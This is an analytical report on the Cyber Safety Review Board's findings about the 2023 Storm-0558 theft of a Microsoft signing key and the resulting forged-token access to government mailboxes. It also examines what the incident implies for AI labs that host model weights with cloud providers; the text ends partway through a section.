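# The Cyber Safety Review Board's Storm-0558 Findings and the Security of AI Model Weights in the Cloud

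## Cloud hosting of model weights and what it means to trust the host

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese state. In May and June 2023, the group read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, with a secret key belonging to Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes in its cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that the government disbanded in early 2025, investigated the case. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

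AI companies have reason to study the case because they keep their most valuable asset, their model weights, on machines owned by cloud providers, including Microsoft. A cloud provider rents out computing power and storage over a network. The largest, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are also called hyperscalers.

### Model weights, and why a theft is permanent

A language model such as Claude or GPT consists of a mathematical structure, called the architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called the weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. In its study of how to protect model weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) used an estimate that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes of storage. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model.

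RAND concentrated on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model, including the data, the research and, above all, the computing. It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and pays only for the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but that is a much smaller secret, and the thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

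Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The thief can easily make more copies, and the developer cannot recall them. RAND pointed to one leak of a leading model that nobody could undo, and perhaps a second, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The developer can monitor people who use its own service, refuse their requests and ban their accounts, but none of these controls work on a copy running on someone else's machine. Microsoft, by contrast, could cancel the stolen key that Storm-0558 was using. It did so on 24 June 2023, and the group went back almost immediately to phishing for passwords, which Microsoft took as a sign that the group had lost its access.

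### Why AI companies rent, and from whom

AI companies put model weights on other companies' machines mainly because they do not own enough specialised chips to train and run leading models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026).

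Sales are another reason. Many businesses already keep their data with a cloud provider and want to use a model there. Serving them multiplies the copies, since the machines that answer requests need the weights at hand. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, noted how many Amazon and Google regions offered Claude. From this Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), inferred that the weights sit in a large number of ordinary data centres. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety and security commitments.)

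In late 2026 Anthropic's main computing suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has also signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It also has contracts with two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda.

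OpenAI long depended on Microsoft, which held the exclusive right to distribute its API through a cloud. The two companies dropped that restriction on 27 April 2026, and OpenAI's models appeared on Amazon's cloud the next day, according to *死对头牵手！GPT住进Gemini家，OpenAI半年集齐三大云* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. On 21 October OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud as well. It had said in 2025 that it was running ChatGPT partly on Google's machines, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型将登陆谷歌云，覆盖三大云服务商* (2026). Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, but AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists Oracle as its largest supplier by contract value, at about $300 billion against $250 billion for Microsoft Azure.

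Contracts of this size make it hard to leave a host. AIStockWire classed $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable, including minimum-spend deals with Amazon, Google and Microsoft under which Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the machines. Anthropic can end those three deals if the supplier fails to fix a material breach. A lab that loses confidence in a provider's security without such a breach could move its weights elsewhere but still have to pay the provider for years.

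### How a cloud service decides who gets in

A cloud provider divides its machines among tenants. A tenant is one customer's separate space within the shared service, and software keeps its files and programs apart from those of other tenants. Some customers pay for more separation. TensorWave, a specialised AI cloud company, will supply OpenAI with capacity that has no other tenants from 2027, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). This arrangement removes the risk from other tenants but does not change the risk from the operator.

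The operator's power lies largely in the control plane, the provider's systems for creating, configuring and granting access to customers' machines and storage. When a lab orders a thousand new servers or lets a new employee open a folder, the control plane carries out the instruction. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a brief from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council (2026), lists the cloud services that AI work depends on. They include the storage that holds the weights, the logging that lets someone reconstruct an intrusion, and the identity system that controls who and what can reach everything else. An intruder who takes over the control plane or the identity system does not need to break into a lab's servers one by one.

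Suppose an engineer at a lab wants to open a file of weights in cloud storage. She signs in to the provider's identity system with a password and a code from her phone. The system issues an authentication token, a short digital statement, valid for the next hour, that the bearer is this engineer from this tenant. It signs the token with the private half of a signing key, which the provider must keep secret. The provider publishes the public half, which can check signatures but not make them. The engineer's computer sends the token to the storage service with her request. The service checks the signature against the public half, reads the name, tenant and expiry time, and sends the file if she is allowed to open it.

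The storage service in this example does not receive the password or the phone code and relies on the signature instead. Someone who has stolen the private half of the signing key can therefore write a token in the engineer's name, sign it and download the file without her password, phone or laptop. Even good training and the best login hardware would not prevent this. The Cyber Safety Review Board called signing keys the "crown jewels" of a cloud provider because their holder can grant itself access to anything within the key's domain. Security engineers call everything that an attacker can reach with one such key its blast radius. Its size depends on how finely the provider has divided its identity system, which varies between providers.

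### The trust boundary

Every security design relies on some parties and has to withstand others, and the trust boundary is the line between them. In this narrow sense, a lab trusts its provider if a failure by the provider would break the lab's security, whatever the lab thinks of the provider's honesty or competence.

In ordinary cloud hosting, a lab has to trust its own engineers, the provider's identity system and control plane, the administrators who run them, and anyone with a pass to the data centre. It treats criminals, foreign intelligence services and the provider's other tenants as untrusted. Habryka concluded that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. This is true of any design in which the provider can read the weights. Confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a machine is working on it, is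 meant to remove the need to trust the provider.

A company that takes on more of its own infrastructure can still have to trust outside firms. Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini described as essentially standing up its own data centres. Outside partners will secure the buildings and power, manage the sites and lease the computing to Anthropic. The programme makes Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it also requires the company to trust these new partners.

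### Intruders, rogue employees and hostile providers

A customer can lose its model weights through its cloud provider in three different ways, which discussions of cloud risk often conflate.

If an outsider breaks into the provider, the provider is also a victim and wants the intruder gone. The customer's safety then depends on how well the provider guards its keys, how soon it notices a theft, and how candidly it reports one.

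When the thief is a rogue employee, the provider still wants to stop the theft, but perimeter defences are of little use because the employee already has a badge and a login. The relevant defences are vetting, narrow permissions, two-person approval for sensitive actions, and logs that the employee cannot alter.

The provider's management may itself order action against a customer, in which case the adversary controls the safeguards against intruders and rogue employees. Habryka argued that a team with an executive's backing would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines that run Claude, and could doctor the access records or divert network traffic to cover its work. He thought it unlikely that anyone would try. He guessed there was about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider such a theft worth the risk within the following year, and people at Anthropic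 disputed even that. Anthropic warned investors that its three main suppliers are also its competitors and may "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs, which is a concern about market intelligence rather than theft. But the same three companies hold large stakes in Anthropic, as Forlini noted, so stealing from it would damage their own investment.

Storm-0558 is evidence of the risk that outside intruders pose to a cloud provider's customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board described an espionage group that used Microsoft's key against Microsoft's customers, and nothing in the Board's findings suggests that Microsoft meant to harm them. Nobody had ruled out a rogue employee, however. One of Microsoft's 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key was that an insider stole it while Microsoft was creating it, and Microsoft still did not know the answer when the Board reported.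 The intrusion therefore does not show how often employees of cloud providers steal.

### The argument from Storm-0558 to AI labs

Drawing conclusions about the security of AI models from a break-in at an email service requires five premises, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Compromise of a provider can expose its customers. The Board's chair and deputy chair wrote that an attacker who gets into a cloud provider can quickly position itself to reach the customers' data. In this case one stolen key, together with a flaw in Microsoft's software, opened essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

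2. Customers may be unable to prevent the intrusion or to see it. Better passwords at the State Department would not have stopped a forged token. The premise has to say "may", because the State Department did notice the intruders, through a log that came only with a premium licence. For most of the victims, only Microsoft was able to establish that they were victims.

3. The provider's own account may be unreliable. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the key had leaked. It realised soon afterwards that the explanation was inaccurate, admitted as much to the Board in November, and corrected it in public in March 2024.

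4. All this holds beyond Microsoft in 2023. The Board's evidence pulls in two directions here. It addressed recommendations to every cloud provider, yet it based its criticism of Microsoft partly on security controls that other providers had and Microsoft lacked.

5. It holds for weights as well as email. Storm-0558 downloaded some 60,000 emails from the State Department, a small load next to the weights of a leading model. RAND expected the sheer size of the files to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The key in question, moreover, opened mailboxes, and a lab does not keep its weights in a mailbox.

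A lab should not rest the security of its weights solely on the provider's word, meaning contract terms, certificates and public statements that the lab has no means of checking. This conclusion does not require labs to leave the cloud, which would be impractical for companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to it. It holds even if such intrusions are rare, because a single successful copy is permanent. What happened at Microsoft is largely on the record, so the argument is weakest where it extends beyond that record, to other providers in later years and to files that are far larger than an inbox and stored in a different place.

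## How one stolen signing key opened mailboxes across many organisations

Microsoft runs two identity systems. The older one, designed more than 20 years ago, signs consumers in to services such as Outlook.com. The newer one, Entra (formerly Azure Active Directory), signs in people at companies, universities and government departments. Each system has its own signing keys, and a consumer key should work only for consumer accounts.

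In 2023, Storm-0558 used a consumer signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to open government mailboxes. This was possible only because several failures coincided. The key was still valid after seven years, the group obtained it, and Microsoft's email service for organisations accepted both a consumer key and tokens that Microsoft had never issued. The Cyber Safety Review Board listed eight technical mechanisms that would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the attack, each already in use at one or more major cloud providers. They act at different stages of an attack, and all have gaps.

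### A key past its retirement date

Cloud providers periodically replace their signing keys, a practice called rotation. The provider starts signing with a new key and removes the old key's public half from its published list of keys for checking signatures. Once services have picked up the new list, they reject anything signed with the old key, so a stolen copy becomes useless.

Microsoft had automated key rotation in its enterprise system and intended to do the same in the consumer system, but had not done so by 2023. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until 2021, when Microsoft stopped rotating them after a major cloud outage linked to manual rotation. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed this when it had trouble strengthening the consumer key systems. Microsoft also had no automatic alerts to notify the responsible teams when an active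 key was getting old.

In *Compromised Microsoft Key*, a July 2023 analysis, the cloud security company Wiz traced the stolen key through archived copies of Microsoft's published lists of keys. One key that had been listed since at least 2016 disappeared between 27 June and 5 July 2023, and its fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. Its certificate gave a validity period of 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021. Microsoft's email service evidently did not enforce the expiry date, because it was still accepting the key more than two years later.

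Automatic rotation at short intervals, such as monthly, is one of the eight mechanisms and would have stopped this attack. The Board thought that the key would also have been invalid by 2023 if Microsoft had taken either of two simpler steps, continuing manual rotation or setting up alerts for ageing keys. The claim about alerts is weaker, because Microsoft had already scheduled this key for removal and then postponed it. Somebody presumably knew the key's age in 2021, and an alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

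Microsoft stopped rotating its keys after a rotation went wrong and interrupted service. Rotation also works only if every service fetches the new list of trusted keys. Wiz warned that applications that had saved the old list would keep accepting the stolen key after Microsoft revoked it. Microsoft advises developers to refresh saved lists at least once a day.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has since addressed these points. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*, the draft recommends shorter lifetimes for keys that several systems or tenants rely on. It also recommends that the owner of a retired key remove it from the published lists, stop accepting it and destroy it.

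### How the group may have obtained the key

Nobody has established publicly how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft first said that it had leaked in a file left by a system crash, but later acknowledged that it lacked evidence for this. A March 2024 addendum to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave the leading hypothesis that operational errors had let key material leave the secure token-signing environment, and that the group had then reached it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account. More than a year later, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still referred to the attack vectors that "we suspect" the group used. BTW Media's *Microsoft, Storm-0558 and the signing key failure* also describes the route as unknown in the public record.

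The engineer joined Microsoft through its April 2020 purchase of Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G and other advanced networking. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had targeted the engineer for their expertise and compromised their computer before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login, which worked from the compromised computer. The group captured an authentication token and replayed it, presenting it as its own, to enter Microsoft's corporate network. This intrusion lasted from April to August 2021. The group searched documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, for information about identity systems and the management of Azure.

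No direct evidence links this 2021 break-in to the theft of the key. Microsoft considers a connection likely because it knows of no other intrusion by Storm-0558 into its network, but this is weak evidence, since Microsoft also failed to notice the theft of the key. The group's interests fit the theory but do not prove it. Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the attackers behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and those attackers had tried to find out where companies kept the keys behind their login systems.

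Microsoft could have kept the group out in 2021 by examining the engineer's computer before letting it connect. The Board advised all large companies to make similar checks on the firms they acquire, because attackers can enter through smaller firms, which may have weaker security.

Secure key storage, one of the eight mechanisms, addresses the theft itself. The provider keeps its keys in isolated systems, where possible in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens on request without releasing the key. In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved the token-signing keys of both identity systems to such hardware-based protection, with automatic rotation. The Board accepted that traditional modules may be impractical at some scales. An intruder who can send requests to a module can also obtain signed tokens without copying the key, but has to stay connected to the provider's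 network to do so, which gives defenders a chance to notice. Since nobody knows how the key was stolen, nobody can be sure that a module would have prevented the theft.

The Board also left open whether the group had taken other keys. Microsoft found no sign that the group had used any others, and it revoked every consumer signing key that had been valid at the time.

### One list for consumer and enterprise keys

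Microsoft designed its systems so that a stolen consumer key would expose only consumer accounts. That separation weakened in September 2018, when Microsoft began publishing consumer and enterprise keys in a single list because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. A valid signature from a key on this list proved only that the token had been signed with a key from one of Microsoft's two systems, so the application also had to check that the key was the right kind for the account named in the token.

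Microsoft documented this requirement, but the software libraries it supplied to developers did not perform the check. In 2022 the developers of Microsoft's own email system switched to the shared list. They assumed the libraries did all the necessary checks and added none of their own. From then on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations, would accept a consumer key's signature on a token for a State Department employee.

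The email system adopted the list the year after Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, the key could never have opened a mailbox at the State Department, even with the flaw in place. If the group stole the key in 2021, the key could at first have opened only consumer mailboxes. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered that the key could also open organisations' mailboxes. It speculated that the group found out by trial and error, and believed that the group had practised getting around Microsoft's security measures in test tenants.

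To prevent such mistakes, the Board recommended that all of a provider's services use common authentication libraries, so that they check tokens with the same code. Microsoft's services used a variety of libraries, which made uniform checking harder and complicated the repair. The Board concluded that without the flaw in token checking, the intrusion would have been far narrower and would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other enterprise customer.

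A complete check in Microsoft's libraries would still have left the consumer accounts open, including those of some of the same officials. A mistake in common code also affects every service at once, and a provider cannot force outside developers to use that code. Wiz pointed out that the check was Microsoft's own extension to OpenID, the public standard for these tokens, and that each application's owner was responsible for implementing it. Microsoft added the check to its official developer kit on 12 July 2023, after the intrusion.

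### From a forged token to a genuine one

The group could use the stolen key without sending it anywhere. The technique, which Microsoft (2023) described in a post on 14 July, worked roughly as follows.

1. On its own machines, the group wrote a token that named a victim and signed it with the stolen key. Microsoft's identity system played no part in this and so had no record of the token.
2. The group presented the token to Outlook Web Access, the version of Outlook that runs in a browser. The service checked the signature, found it valid and treated the group as the victim.
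3. Through Outlook Web Access, the group requested a second token for Exchange Online, which holds the messages. Microsoft's software issued one.
4. A separate design flaw let the group exchange a token of this second kind for a new one, and so keep renewing its access.
5. The group's scripts used these tokens to download emails and attachments. They could send their requests through proxy servers, which hide where traffic comes from.

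A provider can stop this at the second step by recording every token it issues and checking each token it receives against that record. The Board called such tokens stateful. A forged token has a valid signature but no entry in the record, so the service refuses it. The check has to happen where the forged token first arrives. Microsoft's own software had issued Storm-0558's second token, so a check at Exchange Online alone might have found a matching entry.

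Microsoft already had much of the information such a lookup requires. Its analysts first suspected that the group had stolen ordinary tokens from infected devices. They recognised the forgery after finding that the credentials used at Exchange Online matched no enterprise tokens in Microsoft's logs. They made this comparison days after the State Department reported the intrusion, whereas a stateful system makes it before opening the mailbox.

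Linkable tokens, another of the eight mechanisms, would have made the investigation easier. The provider marks all the tokens that come from one sign-in and shows the connection in its logs. An investigator can then trace a suspicious download back to its sign-in, or discover that there was none. The logs Microsoft gave its customers did not show how Storm-0558's tokens were related. But linking alone does not block an intruder, and it helps only customers who have the logs and can analyse them or set up automatic responses.

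Some providers also put proprietary data into the tokens they generate. If a token lacks this data, the provider did not generate it, even if its signature is valid. The Board thought this check was useful only as an early warning, because an attacker who studies enough genuine tokens may learn to reproduce the data.

### The victims

Storm-0558 compromised 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. At least 391 of the accounts were in the United States. Microsoft (2023) initially put the number of organisations at about 25. Three of the organisations were think tanks. The organisations outside the United States included four foreign government bodies, three private organisations and four educational ones.

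The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. By 19 June the department had identified six compromised accounts. It found six more over the following days, and later a thirteenth from data on a server the group had rented. Some belonged to staff preparing for Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. The group also read the official and personal mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus.

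The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, but the Board heard that access may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs that companies usually keep for only 30 days.

### When Microsoft cut off the key

The Board's timeline has Microsoft invalidating the stolen key on 24 June 2023. The same report dates Microsoft's discovery that the group was using this key to 26 June. It does not explain why Microsoft would have cancelled the key two days before finding out about its misuse. For the earlier date, the Board cited an anonymised source and Microsoft's post of 14 July. That post gives no countermeasure for 24 June, and Microsoft instead listed four later steps:

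- On 26 June, Outlook Web Access stopped renewing the tokens that the group had been exchanging for new ones.
- On 27 June, Microsoft blocked tokens signed with the stolen key in Outlook Web Access, which ended the group's access to enterprise email.
- On 29 June, Microsoft finished replacing the key.
- On 3 July, Microsoft blocked the use of the key for all affected consumer customers, so that tokens issued earlier would stop working.

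Other evidence favours the later dates. The archived lists that Wiz examined still contained the key on 27 June. Microsoft also observed that the group kept its dedicated token servers running until 4 July, about a day after the last of the four steps. Microsoft took the group's return to phishing as a sign that it had shut the group out, but this does not settle the date because the Board's report links the return to 24 June in one passage and to 27 June in another. Microsoft may have taken a partial measure on 24 June that it did not list. If it did not, access to enterprise email more likely ended on 27 June, 11 days after the State Department contacted Microsoft.

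### What else the key could have opened

The key could have exposed far more than the number of victims suggests. According to the Board, the group could have used it not only on Exchange Online but also on other Microsoft cloud applications, and on other companies' applications that rely on Microsoft to sign users in. Some of these applications trusted consumer keys on purpose, because they served consumers, and others did so by mistake.

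Wiz worked out which applications would have accepted the key. This depended on whose accounts an application was built for and which version of Microsoft's sign-in protocol it used.

| Application accepts | Whom the holder of the key could impersonate |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Any user |
| Personal accounts and those of any organisation | Any user with a personal account, and people at organisations if the developer had left out the check on the kind of key |
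| Accounts of any organisation, but no personal ones | Nobody, unless the developer had used the shared key list by mistake |
| Accounts of one organisation only | Nobody |
| Any accounts, through version 1.0 of the protocol | Nobody |

The Microsoft services that Wiz named as affected were Outlook, SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams. It did not name Azure's storage service or control plane, so its analysis does not show that this key could have reached files such as model weights. But Wiz also wrote that the signing keys of any large identity provider can give immediate access to "any email box, file service or cloud account".

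Microsoft observed forged tokens only in Outlook Web Access and Outlook.com. CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach* reports that when Microsoft was asked about the wider uses Wiz had described, it replied that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild". Microsoft based its confidence on extensive log analysis and on tracking the group directly. It believed Storm-0558 had limited itself, weighing the information the group wanted against the risk of detection.

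This is reasonable evidence about Microsoft's own services but much weaker about other companies' applications. Wiz estimated that millions of applications had been potentially vulnerable and that most lacked the logs to tell whether anyone had used a forged token. An intruder who had already entered an application could also have created a separate access key or a back door there, which would have kept working after Microsoft cancelled the signing key.

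Giving each customer its own signing key is the most direct way to limit how many organisations one stolen key can expose. A key for the Commerce Department could not have produced a valid token for the State Department, and Storm-0558 would have needed 22 keys to enter 22 organisations. The benefit shrinks if the provider stores all the keys in one place, where an intruder could take many at once. For the customer an attacker most wants to reach, the theft of its own key is as dangerous as the theft of one that works everywhere. Microsoft's progress summary, *Secure Future Initiative*, reports that the company has since divided up many types of key and limited the scope of sensitive ones.

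### Rotation compared with a record of issued tokens

Automatic rotation and stateful tokens would each have stopped Storm-0558 from using the 2016 key, but they protect against different thefts. If Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys every month, the key from April 2016 would have been retired in May 2016. Even if Storm-0558 had later found a copy in a forgotten file, no service would have accepted it in 2023.

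Suppose the group steals a current key ten days into its month of use. It then has about 20 days to forge tokens for anyone within the key's reach. To keep its access for six weeks, as it did in 2023, it would also have to steal the next key, which is harder than stealing one, but an intruder with a lasting foothold near the keys could do it. Rotation gives little protection against a thief who can take everything in one visit, and it does not alert the provider to the theft.

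A record of issued tokens works equally well whether the group forges a token with a seven-year-old key or with this month's, since neither token is in the record. The service refuses the first attempt. The refusal also alerts the provider that somebody else has the key, because the token has a valid signature but the provider never issued it.

The record does not stop a thief who steals a genuine token, because that token has an entry. It also does not stop an intruder who can make the identity system issue a token or can add entries to the record. The provider also has to compare each token's details, including the user's name, with the record. Otherwise a forger could copy a genuine token's identifier into a false one. The Board noted that outside services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system cannot use this approach. Many of the applications that Wiz considered vulnerable are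 of this type, so key rotation still matters for them.

Cost is another obstacle to looking up each token, because the lookup requires a database that is available whenever somebody presents a token. Any service can check a signature on its own. Trend Micro's *Nimbus 2000 Initiative Findings* describes tokens that need no lookup as efficient but risky when somebody steals a signing key, and it found that complexity and integration costs hold back the safer alternatives. Microsoft now reports "high coverage for critical tokens", which implies that some tokens still aren't looked up.

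### The designs at Google, Amazon and Oracle

Three of Microsoft's competitors had built their identity systems differently. The Board based its descriptions of these systems on meetings with the companies and reported no independent tests. It found each of the eight mechanisms at one or more major providers, but no single provider necessarily had all eight.

Google's system, redesigned after Operation Aurora, uses both of the mechanisms compared above. Google relies on stateful tokens as far as possible, giving each credential a unique identifier and recording it in a database. Where it still uses tokens that need no lookup, it has made them expire sooner. It also rotates keys automatically where it can, which leaves an attacker less time to find and steal an active key.

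Microsoft's system used bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Amazon Web Services and Oracle instead have customers sign each request. At Amazon Web Services, each user or role has its own secret key, which is never sent with the request and does not sign anything directly. Software derives narrower signing keys from it and uses those to sign each request. Someone who intercepts a signed request can at most repeat the same action. Oracle requires each tenant to have its own key pair, which signs every request the tenant sends over an encrypted connection.

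These designs resemble what the Board called bound tokens, which are valid only for a particular request or network session. Binding makes a stolen token useless elsewhere. It might have stopped Storm-0558 from replaying the engineer's token in 2021, unless the group was working from the engineer's own computer. It would also have saved time in 2023, when British investigators spent the first two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft initially suggested that tokens had been stolen.

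Binding alone would not have prevented the forgeries, because a group that holds the provider's signing key can write a token and bind it to its own machine. Amazon's and Oracle's designs protect against this by combining signed requests with separate keys for each customer, so no single key can be used to forge requests from everybody. An attacker who steals one customer's key can still act in that customer's name, but can't use the key to get into other customers' accounts.

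## The finding that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. This went further than telling Microsoft to adopt the protections its competitors had. Security culture means the priorities and habits that determine how an organisation weighs security against cost, features and uptime. The finding matters more to customers than any single fault, because a company with the wrong priorities will keep producing new faults even if it can repair each one in days.

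### The seven grounds

The Board gave seven grounds for its conclusion:

1. Microsoft made a "cascade" of avoidable errors that allowed the intrusion to succeed.
2. Microsoft did not discover the theft of its signing key on its own. A customer, the State Department, had to report the suspicious activity.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021 Microsoft failed to notice that an engineer from a newly acquired company had a compromised laptop, and let it connect to the corporate network.
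5. Microsoft left inaccurate public statements about the intrusion uncorrected for months.
6. In a separate incident, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, a Russian group called Midnight Blizzard got into sensitive corporate email, source code and internal systems.
7. So many essential services depend on Microsoft's products that the company has to meet the highest standards of security, accountability and transparency.

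The Board's seven reasons for this finding are not independent pieces of evidence. Microsoft's importance is a reason to hold it to a high standard, but does not show that it fell below that standard. The Board counts the lack of automatic key rotation twice, as an avoidable error and as a missing control that other providers had. It also cited the Russian intrusion as a sign that the weaknesses had persisted, but did not investigate that intrusion, which was outside its remit.

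The Board conceded that "any one of the failings described above might be understandable", but it took them together as evidence of a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security investment and rigorous risk management.

### From a failed control to a deficient culture

The halted key rotation shows the difference between a failed control, a bad decision and a deficient culture. Microsoft replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, and in 2021 this procedure was linked to a major cloud outage. That was a failed control, which could happen at any company.

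Microsoft then stopped rotating the keys. A pause of a few weeks to repair the procedure would have been reasonable, since rotation had just interrupted service and the danger from an old key was still hypothetical.

The pause was still in effect when Storm-0558 attacked about two years later, and Microsoft had added neither automation nor alerts to make up for it. An organisation with good security habits makes a named person responsible for any safeguard it suspends, and sets a date for that person to restore it or justify the delay. Two years without a remedy suggest that Microsoft's security culture lacked this habit, at least for these keys.

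The Board called the halt and the failure to prioritise automation "troubling examples" of how Microsoft made decisions. But it did not report who stopped the rotation, whether anyone objected, or what automation would have cost. It also gave no figures for Microsoft's security spending, although weak investment is part of its verdict.

Two explanations fit the published facts. Managers may have understood the risk and preferred to have engineers build new features, or the work may have had no clear owner, so nobody weighed the risk. Both would reflect badly on Microsoft, but they call for different remedies. Postponing new features would free engineers to do the work in the first case, but might change little in the second.

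### How much the pattern adds

Several failings point to a common cause only if they would be unlikely to occur together without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failing has a 30% chance of occurring at a company with a good security culture and a 60% chance at one with a bad culture. Observing that failing doubles the odds that the culture is bad. Three such failings, if independent, multiply the odds by eight. If all three have the same local cause, such as one neglected system, they count as a single failing and only double the odds.

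The halted rotation, the missing automation and the missing alerts all concern Microsoft's ageing consumer key system, so together they should count for little more than one failing. The best support for the Board's inference that the security culture was inadequate is that other mistakes happened in groups that probably had little to do with one another but answered to the same senior management. Email developers left out a check on tokens, the process for vetting acquisitions missed a compromised laptop, and whoever approved public statements left an error uncorrected.

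The number of failures on the list is much weaker support for the finding. Investigators study intrusions that succeeded, and a system with several layers of defence is usually breached only when several of them fail. Almost any serious intrusion will therefore look like a cascade of failures afterwards, even at a careful company that was unlucky.

### Old systems, a skilled attacker and hindsight

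The age of Microsoft's consumer identity system helps explain why key rotation was manual and why changing it was risky, but not the compromised laptop or why the email developers left out the token check in 2022. Microsoft also knew how to automate rotation, because it had done so in its enterprise system.

By 2023, the state of the old system was partly a result of Microsoft's choices about what to rebuild first. In his April 2024 post *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Rob Joyce, who served on the Board for the National Security Agency, wrote that a root cause was decisions that gave security too low a priority (Joyce, 2024). He also credited Microsoft with significant effort to eliminate "tech debt", the backlog of postponed repairs.

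Storm-0558's skill might explain how it stole the key, but not why a key created in 2016 still worked in 2023. According to the Board, the FBI considered the group highly sophisticated, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US civilian government networks, noted its knowledge of identity systems. Such a group might defeat even a careful company, but how much skill this theft required is unknown because nobody knows how the group obtained the key.

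The group's history also counts against Microsoft. Researchers link Storm-0558 to the 2009 Aurora attacks and to a 2011 intrusion at RSA, in which hackers stole the secrets used to generate login codes for tens of millions of people. Google made the connection to Storm-0558 only after the 2023 intrusion, but the earlier attacks were already public. Cloud providers had more than a decade's warning that capable hackers were looking for this kind of secret.

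Hindsight is a more serious problem, because a large company has thousands of known weaknesses and the one that hackers exploit looks obvious only afterwards. The fairest test is what Microsoft knew at the time. Before the intrusion, it had planned to retire the 2016 key and automate the rotation of consumer keys. Criticism on these points does not depend on hindsight, nor does criticism of its published explanation of the theft, which it soon knew was inaccurate.

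Criticism of the token check relies to some extent on hindsight, because Microsoft did not know about that flaw until it investigated the intrusion. The laptop is harder to judge. Microsoft told the Board that it checks acquired companies for signs of compromise where the risk and the terms of the deal call for it. The Board did not report whether Microsoft did so in this case.

### The comparison with other providers

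Any large company might look bad after months of close examination. The Secretary of Homeland Security announced the review of Microsoft in August 2023, and the Board finished it in March 2024. The Board did not examine how Amazon or Google decided which repairs to postpone.

The Board argued that other major providers had faced the same threat and responded better. It found that they changed how their identity systems worked after the Aurora attacks, while Microsoft did not sufficiently prioritise rebuilding its older systems. If this is right, neither the attackers' skill nor the technology of the time can fully explain Microsoft's position.

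The evidence for this comparison is thin. The Board relied on what Google, Amazon Web Services and Oracle told it, and these companies compete with Microsoft and had reason to present themselves well. The Board cited an anonymised source and its meeting with Google for the claim that providers had responded to Aurora. Google was a victim of Aurora, which gave it an unusually strong motive to rebuild. The Board also did not say whether the other providers had to convert a system as old as Microsoft's consumer system.

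Outsiders can verify some of the descriptions of cloud providers' practices. For example, Amazon publishes its method for signing requests because customers' software has to use it. Outsiders cannot check in the same way whether Google looks up tokens in an internal database, or how often it makes exceptions. The Board recommended that CISA ask the major providers each year which protections they use, publish the answers, and name any company that refused to provide information.

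The Board's comparison of Microsoft with other companies is fairly good evidence that Microsoft lacked protections that were feasible and in use elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence about culture, because the Board compared the companies' technology, not how they made decisions. There is good evidence for the narrower finding that Microsoft knew of weaknesses in the system guarding some of its most powerful keys and left them in place for years. The verdict on the whole company is plausible, but establishing it would take evidence from inside Microsoft that the Board did not publish.

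### What the Board asked Microsoft to change

The Board addressed the first three of its 25 recommendations to priorities and accountability:

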